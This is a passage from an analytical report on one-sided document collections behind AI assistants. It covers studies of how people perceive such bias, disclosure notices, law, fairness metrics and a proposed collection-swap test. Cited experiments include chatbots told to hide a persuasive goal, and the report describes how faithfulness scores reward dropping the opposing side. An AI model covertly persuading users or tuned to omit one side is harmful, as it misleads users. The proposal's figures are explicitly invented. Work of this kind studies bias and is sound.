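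Having warned visitors with a notice on the website, the landlords' association's staff might feel free to instruct the language model to argue harder, or to drop the few independent papers they had planned to add. The model itself isn't paid by results and has no evident reason to exaggerate because of the notice. The public record should therefore include the staff's instructions to the model on contested questions as well as the documents.

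### Whether readers notice a slanted collection

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) found in *Generative Echo Chamber?* that people often can't spot a one-sided assistant unaided when they agree with it, which makes a notice more important. Participants researched universal health care, sanctuary cities or student debt, then wrote a short essay. In the first of two experiments, 115 people used a conventional search page, a GPT-4 assistant that gave references, or one that didn't. All three systems searched the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic.

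Sharma and colleagues measured the share of each person's queries that favoured their existing view, minus the share that went against it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with conventional search, 15.0 with the assistant, and 16.2 with the assistant and references. People asked the assistant more leading questions than they asked conventional search, and seeing its sources made no difference to this.

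The second experiment compared neutral assistants with slanted ones. Its 223 participants included the people who had used the assistants in the first experiment. To make the slanted versions, Sharma and colleagues removed every document that argued for one side, kept the neutral ones, and instructed the model to favour the other side. Participants then rated the system on a scale where 3 meant unbiased and higher numbers meant biased towards the participant's own view.

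| | Assistant agrees with the user | Neutral | Assistant disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived slant | 3.28 | 3.05 | 2.64 |
| Queries favouring the user's view, net | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Essay sentences favouring the user's view, net | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |

People recognised the slant when it went against their views, but when it matched them, their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the neutral system, even though they asked far more one-sided questions. So a tenant is likely to suspect the landlords' assistant without any notice, while a visitor who already dislikes rent control probably needs one. The slanted assistants differed from the neutral one in both documents and instructions, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the missing documents mattered. Sharma and colleagues also didn't test whether a notice would have helped.

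### Which notices change people's minds

Telling people that they are dealing with AI has little effect on how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Labels naming an AI or a human expert as the author did not significantly affect how much their attitudes changed.

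*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a label identifying a chatbot as AI with a fuller notice. In the study, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. The bot was instructed to use facts and evidence and to hide its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label, but only 6.3 when the notice also quoted the bot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal. At least 98% of each group already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, so the basic label gave them no new information.

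Other explicit warnings have had less effect. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked people to choose an e-book with help from an AI assistant instructed to promote a fifth of the catalogue. Without a warning, 61.2% chose a promoted book. When participants knew in advance that the assistant would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them, 55.5% did, which was not a significant difference. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering AI system. Banners that warned of flattery made participants see the system as less objective but had limited effect on whether its advice influenced them.

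The type of question may explain part of the difference. People can enjoy a book no matter who paid to promote it, so a "Sponsored" label gives them little reason to change their choice. But if a bot has been told to argue for one policy, users have good reason to doubt that it has presented all the evidence. If this explanation is right, the landlords' notice should say that the papers represent one side, because the association's name alone may work no better than the word "Sponsored".

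Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested notices about what a retrieval assistant's answer leaves out. Crowd workers chose which of two answers they trusted more, one covering a topic broadly and the other only one aspect of it. They then chose again after seeing a notice under the narrow answer that named the missing aspects. In 19 of 100 comparisons, they switched from the narrow answer to the broad one. With two kinds of notice about sources, they switched in 23 and 27 of 100. Only 21 people took part, and some dismissed sources as irrelevant to subjective questions, so these notices may work less well on contested questions. People using a real assistant would also have no broader answer to compare with the narrow one.

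These experiments measured persuasion, trust or choice, and none measured whether a notice made people's beliefs more accurate. Halving an assistant's influence is an improvement only if its influence was too large. Most of the economists polled in 2012 would probably agree with the landlords about supply, so a visitor who rejected the association's answer because of a notice could end up further from the best available evidence. A notice that links to independent research carries less of this risk than one that only warns.

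Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that the fuller notice made people judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and favour stronger penalties against it. Owners with the most to disclose therefore have a reason not to volunteer it.

### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to add the marks.

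Organisations that use AI systems have separate duties, which the European Commission says cover emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes, and text published on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control. A private reply to one visitor may not count as published text. Even if it did, the association would only have to disclose that AI had written it. None of these duties requires an owner to describe its collection.

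Another part of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. That is closer to a disclosure about documents, but it applies to the company that trained the model, and the papers an association loads for retrieval aren't training content.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses to leave out material information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision about a transaction, if the omission is likely to change that decision. If a manufacturer's assistant searches only the company's own manuals and tells a customer that cheaper filters are unsafe, leaving out independent tests that found them safe could break this rule. The rule usually wouldn't apply when a visitor asks whether rent control reduces supply, because the visitor is usually forming a political opinion rather than deciding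 about a transaction.

United States law makes a similar distinction. The Federal Trade Commission can act against an omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices about a product or service. Its authority doesn't cover most charities, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that it does cover a non-profit association that brings substantial economic benefits to its profit-making members. The Commission could therefore act against a landlords' association if, for instance, the association's assistant gave misleading answers about a tenant-screening service it sells. But the First Amendment strongly protects what the association publishes about rent control as public policy.

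For political material, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising. These require advertisements to carry a political label, the sponsor's name, and an explanation of how any targeting with personal data works. The rules don't cover chatbots, but a similar rule for assistants could require the owner to disclose its interest and its instructions. Another could require it to disclose how it selects documents. Since the owner would write the disclosure, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that it should be binding and open to audit. An auditor of a collection would also need to see the documents the owner rejected.

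## Measuring fairness on contested questions

Even an auditor who could see every document the landlords' association loaded or rejected would need a way to score the assistant's answers for fairness. The usual scores for retrieval assistants measure grounding, or how well the retrieved documents support an answer, and this assistant's answers are well grounded. Model developers also publish tests of political even-handedness, but a model can do well on those and still give one-sided answers when its documents are one-sided.

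### What a faithfulness score rewards

Faithfulness, one of the RAGAS scores, is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{claims the passages support}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

The association's briefs support all three claims in the landlords' answer about rent control, so the answer's faithfulness score is 1. If the assistant adds two points from the model's general knowledge, one about exemptions for new buildings and one about tenants' security, the answer becomes more balanced, but its score falls to 3/5, or 0.6, because no passage supports the new points. An owner who adjusted the assistant to raise its faithfulness would teach it to leave out the tenants' case.

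Comparing the answer with a reference answer could reveal the omission, but only if the person who wrote the reference knew the tenants' arguments and included them.

### Grounding and balance in the same answers

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured both properties in public AI search products and in "deep research" modes, which search repeatedly and write long reports. It used browser scripts to ask nine such systems 303 questions, 168 of them on debates from ProCon. GPT-5 split the answers into statements and labelled each statement in the debate answers as for, against or neutral.

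An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for and one against. It counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and a model judge gave its tone the highest confidence rating. The last column below covers all 303 questions and gives the share of relevant statements that none of the product's listed sources supported.

| Product, August 2025 | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements |
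|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% |

GPT-5 deep research had by far the best grounding, yet more than half of its debate answers were one-sided. YouChat and Perplexity gave one-sided answers at the same rate, though their grounding differed considerably. Perplexity's ordinary search did worse than its research mode. It gave one-sided answers to over 83% of the debate questions, nearly all in a very confident tone.

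The one-sidedness measure is crude. An answer with 29 statements for and one against passes, while an answer with only neutral statements fails. That may be partly why Copilot had the highest rate of one-sided answers but no overconfident ones. The debate questions were also leading. Someone who asks "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" has asked for one side's reasons, so the rates probably overstate how one-sided the products would be on neutral questions. The products have also changed since August 2025.

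### Developers' tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, which range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the slant of the user's prompt
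- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one perspective more fully than another when the user hasn't asked for one side
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and the reasoning model o3 scored 0.138, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias, while charged prompts produced more, and charged liberal prompts produced the most. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

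OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses must be higher. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones.

A one-sided collection would cause the fourth kind of bias, but OpenAI left web search out of the test because separate systems handle retrieval and the choice of sources. The scores therefore measure how the model covers a debate from what it learned in training, and an owner can't assume that the model will be as balanced when the landlords' passages are in its prompt.

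Anthropic compares a model's answers to prompts from opposing political viewpoints. A model that defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence scores badly. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In an earlier round that included competitors' models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*.

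The scores have since risen further. Anthropic reported 99% for its Claude 5.5 models on October 14, 2026, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, then tested two of those models on 36 pairs of its own mirror-image prompts. A judge model from another company rated the answers even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. With so few pairs, a result of 34 is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%, so this test can't confirm or contradict the 99%.

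Paired prompts would work well on the landlords' assistant. It could write several paragraphs with citations when asked for the best case against rent control, but would have almost nothing to cite when asked for the best case in favour. However, paired prompts can miss the bias of a model that tells each side what it wants to hear, because such a model treats both sides alike. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues show GPT-5 deep research giving one-sided answers to opposite framings of the same debate. A grader that only compared the two answers could call them even-handed, while DeepTRACE counts both as one-sided.

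Anthropic also checked how often its models searched the web when people asked about the 2026 US midterm elections. Across more than 600 prompts, Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. Search results can therefore influence nearly all such answers, but the check recorded only whether the models searched.

### Outside tests of models

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured political slant by asking more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans and Democrats both saw this, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times Google's. The averages for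 Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

When the researchers prompted models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased, rated their quality higher and trusted them more. But Hall acknowledges that an answer can seem neutral and be wrong, or be correct and seem slanted. Ratings are also a poor way to detect omissions. Someone who doesn't know that many rent-control laws exempt new buildings can't mark an answer down for leaving that out. The participants in Sharma and colleagues' experiment also hardly noticed a slant that matched their own views.

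The Washington Post reused the questions but had a reporter judge the answers. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked each model for answers of no more than 30 words and recorded whether they included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

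Models marketed as conservative also leaned left, so an owner's description of its assistant is a poor substitute for testing it. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still took a wholly left-leaning position more often than a wholly right-leaning one. The right-wing social network Gab describes its model, Arya, as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", but Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times more often than a right-leaning one.

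OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers, and Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use its products. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the method is unsound. The word limit is a weakness, since a model that would explain both sides in 300 words may pick one when it has only 30. But Gemini fit both sides within the same limit, so the limit can't fully explain the other models' results.

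The scoring also rewards false balance. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for its resources. It gave arguments against doing so as well, and the Post's categories treat that answer the same way as a balanced answer about taxes.

OpenAI's models did much better in a Swedish study. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on just over 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 Swedish political issues. The models were given 77 kinds of writing task, including analyses and social media posts. The researchers labelled each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the issue as worded, then compared the results with the parties' positions. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT stood out because most of its texts were neutral and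 balanced. Grok deviated considerably on migration, crime and gender.

So GPT was the most skewed model in one test and notably balanced in the other. The tests differed in language, topics, tasks and length, and perhaps in the version of GPT. They also judged balance by different standards, because a position in the middle of Swedish politics can be on the left in the United States. An owner should therefore test a model on the kinds of questions their users ask, in the users' language, before relying on either result.

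### Tests of whole products

Schaul tested the models through APIs and supplied the instructions. The public chatbots can have different instructions, web search and a memory of earlier conversations, any of which could change the answers. Arya's results might also differ on Gab's own site. For a retrieval assistant, the choice of sources matters most, and it varies considerably between products.

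Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five AI models the same question about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the 2026 midterms. Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own sites, while more than half of Claude's were to news. Two models with equal scores on a test without search could therefore give voters quite different accounts of a race.

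*Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* (Reuter, 2026) describes an audit of the AI summaries in Google's search results before three German state elections. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated systems, ran nearly 4,500 queries in July 2026, using access that EU law gives to researchers. Google showed summaries less often for election questions than for non-political ones. Questions about polls never produced a summary, but 40% to 50% of those about parties and candidates did. Nearly half of the links in the summaries led to fewer than ten sources, and YouTube, which Google owns, appeared more often than average.

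AlgorithmWatch also found that the summaries often described candidates' positions in positive rather than neutral terms, and suggests that the model's tendency to flatter users may be the cause. The sources could be another cause. Party websites were among the ten most cited, and a summary that closely follows a party's page will probably adopt some of its wording. Google replied that it designs its AI search features to be neutral and objective, and that they draw on a wide variety of sources.

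The Swiss branch of AlgorithmWatch and the University of Zurich ran a larger audit before a June 2026 referendum on limiting Switzerland's population to 10 million. *Restricted (Over)view*, by Hertweck, describes 192,976 automated searches on Google and Bing, using queries that reflected both sides' language. About a quarter of the searches returned an AI summary. The summaries contained roughly 940,000 citations, but 78 pages accounted for more than half of them.

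That concentration let seven people label the sources of about 82% of all citations by reading 638 pages. Collecting the data was harder. Bing's summaries almost disappeared within days, possibly because Microsoft had detected the automated queries, and Google kept changing the layout of its results page. An owner testing its own assistant has neither problem, and the landlords could label all 200 of their papers.

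Product audits can also check whether answers identify sources that have a stake in the question. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit of seven chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In 48.2% of 168 election answers, the chatbots cited at least one site that looked like local news but had partisan backing. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells source labels, so it has an interest in this finding, but others can easily check the count.

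*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), an audit by a Princeton team, reports preliminary results showing that personalisation shifted ChatGPT's answers slightly towards the user's own party. In the last days before the midterms, 160 users asked the same questions in their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off, so the team could account for random variation between answers. Turning memory on shifted answers by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT explicitly recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

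Audits of finished products can find a slant but often can't identify its cause. Fratzscher (2026), in *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, reports on a study of five chatbots in which xAI's SuperGrok rated the far-right AfD as the most effective future government on nearly half of the economic and social indicators. SuperGrok relied mostly on the AfD's own sources, which Fratzscher takes as a sign of conscious or even intentional distortion. The model might have favoured the party and searched for its material, or it might have retrieved that material first and based its ratings on it. Giving the same model different documents would help separate the two explanations.

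### A collection-swap test

The test below is this report's own proposal, and all of its results are invented. It changes only the documents and keeps the model, its instructions, the retriever and the questions the same. MILLSTONE similarly swaps the arguments in a prompt, but it has no retriever and makes the model choose a side. In this test, the assistant searches a collection and writes an ordinary answer.

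1. The tester builds three collections of 200 papers. One contains only papers in favour of rent control, from a tenants' union. Another contains only papers against it, from the landlords' association. The third is a public library's collection, with 100 papers from each side. The papers should be similar in length, date and type.
2. The tester writes 40 neutrally worded questions on contested aspects of rent control, and 20 questions on settled matters such as whether lead paint harms children. Some papers in the landlords' collection are old trade pamphlets that play down the danger of lead, and the library's collection includes a few of them too.
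3. The assistant answers every question five times from each collection. It does this once without knowing whose collection it is searching, with all organisations' names removed from the papers, and once with the owner named in its instructions. That makes 1,800 answers.
4. Graders who can't see which collection produced an answer label its stance as +1 for rent control, −1 against or 0 for neutral. They also record which arguments it includes. A separate grader, who knows what each collection contains, checks what the answer tells users about it.

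The average stances on the contested questions might be:

| Collection | Owner not named | Owner named |
|---|---|---|
| For rent control | +0.70 | +0.62 |
| Against rent control | −0.80 | −0.64 |
| Mixed | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The stance shift is half the average difference between the answers from the two one-sided collections:

$$\text{stance shift}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{v_{\text{for}}(q)-v_{\text{against}}(q)}{2}$$

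Here *Q* is the set of contested questions and *v*(*q*) is the average label of the five answers to question *q*. A shift of 1 means the answers always favor the collection's side, and 0 means the collection makes no difference on average. The shift is (0.70 + 0.80)/2 = 0.75 without the owner's name and (0.62 + 0.64)/2 = 0.63 with it, so naming the interested owner slightly reduces the collection's effect on the answers.

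The stance shift compares answers to the same question, so it stays large even when one-sided answers to different questions cancel out in the average stance score.

The test also measures how many of the absent side's arguments an answer includes, since its stance alone doesn't show this. Before the test, people from both sides list each side's main arguments on every question. If the tenants' list has four arguments and an answer from the landlords' papers includes one of them, the answer's coverage of the absent side is 25%. A scope statement counts only if it correctly identifies what the collection leaves out. A warning that the library's collection has no tenants' research would count as an error, because that collection has some.

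The questions with settled answers test for false balance. For example, an answer fails if it presents the danger of lead paint as an open question. If it denies the danger, the grader records a factual error instead.

Suppose the owner also tries a version of the assistant with an instruction to present both sides and permission to use general knowledge. The results might then be:

| Measure | Owner not named | Owner named | Owner named, told to present both sides |
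|---|---|---|---|
| Stance shift | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Coverage of the absent side | 11% | 16% | 48% |
| Correct scope statements | 4% | 42% | 45% |
| Settled questions presented as open | 6% | 6% | 31% |

Naming the owner mainly makes the assistant more open about its sources, and rarely leads it to add the other side's arguments. Instructing it to present both sides adds many of those arguments, but also leads it to treat nearly a third of the settled questions as open. The owner could keep the instruction only for contested questions.

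A single overall score would hide that trade-off. For example, Forum AI's 2026 study of four chatbots found that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The combined figure doesn't show how many answers were biased, which a developer would need to know before trying to fix the bias.

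The test also needs enough questions. Repeating a question shows how much the model's answers to it vary but adds little information about other questions, so the margin of error depends mainly on the number of questions (40), not the number of answers (200 per condition). Suppose naming the owner reduces the shift by 0.12 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions. The 95% margin of error is then about 1.96 × 0.25/√40, or 0.08, so the effect is probably real but could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.20. With ten questions, the margin would be about 0.15, and the tester couldn't rule out zero.

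The collections will never match perfectly. Tenants' groups may write more about evictions and landlords more about construction, so a question about housing supply could retrieve better passages from one collection than from the other. The tester should save the retrieved passages and check whether weak answers come from poor passages or from the model's use of good ones. Outsiders usually can't load documents into somebody else's assistant. They could run the test on the same model with similar instructions, but that wouldn't test the owner's retriever.

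### Graders, topics and labels

A grader with a political leaning can make a biased assistant look neutral. The risk is greatest when a model grades its own answers, as GPT-5 thinking did in OpenAI's test. Using judges from different companies helps. The Princeton team used one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and did not tell either model which answers were personalised. But the two could still share a leaning, because developers train their models on much of the same text. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found political bias in models' ratings of news sources.

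The collection-swap test is partly protected against grader bias. If a grader places every answer 0.1 too far towards "against", the averages of +0.70 and −0.80 become +0.60 and −0.90, and the stance shift is still 0.75. However, the score for the mixed collection would wrongly move from −0.05 to −0.15. Graders can also favour one side less uniformly, for example by recognising an argument only when it appears in familiar words, and subtraction doesn't remove that bias.

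People therefore need to check a sample. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared their model judge with human annotators and found correlations of 0.72 for confidence and 0.62 for whether a source supported a statement, where 1 is perfect. The correlation for source support is only moderate, and their measures of grounding depend on those judgments. In the Post's test, a model agreed with the reporter's labels 98% of the time. That shows the labels were easy to reproduce, but a reporter with different politics might have chosen different ones.

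The choice of topics can determine the result of a fairness test. If a tester picks mostly questions on which the evidence favours the left, an accurate assistant will look left-leaning, and the same is true of the right. OpenAI took its topics from the main US parties' platforms and from cultural disputes, which gives both parties some influence but leaves out arguments that neither makes. DeepTRACE, MILLSTONE and Yang and colleagues' experiment all used ProCon, so any slant in how that site frames debates could affect all three. Models have probably also been trained on its arguments, so these tests could overstate how well they cover both sides of an obscure local dispute.

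A tester can reduce these problems by publishing a rule for choosing topics before running any model. For the landlords' assistant, the rule might be to take the 40 contested questions visitors ask most often. Outside researchers, not the association, should decide which questions are settled.

Labelling the sides can be difficult even in a yes-or-no referendum. The Swiss initiative's official name included the words "sustainability initiative", which its supporters used as a slogan, while opponents called it the "chaos initiative". Hertweck's team grouped the sustainability searches with the supporters' side but noted that they could also count as neutral. The team left one set of opponents' terms out of its analysis to keep the two sides roughly equal. When at least two people labelled the same page, they agreed on its subject 87% of the time. When they agreed on the subject, they also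 agreed on the page's exact position 83% of the time, so they agreed on both for a little over 70% of these pages.

Labels are easier to get from ratings of news outlets, but these ratings cover fewer documents. Zhang and colleagues used the site Media Bias/Fact Check to study sources in six AI search products. The site rates only news websites, so it would have no rating for most documents in a collection of research papers. An outlet's general leaning is also an unreliable guide to its position on rent control.

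In the landlords' case, the association, the tenants' union and a researcher who works for neither could each label the same sample of answers. If the stance shift were 0.58 with the association's labels and 0.69 with the union's, both results would show that the documents strongly affect the answers. If the two groups' labels led to opposite conclusions about the mixed collection, the tester should publish both results and not claim that the assistant is balanced.
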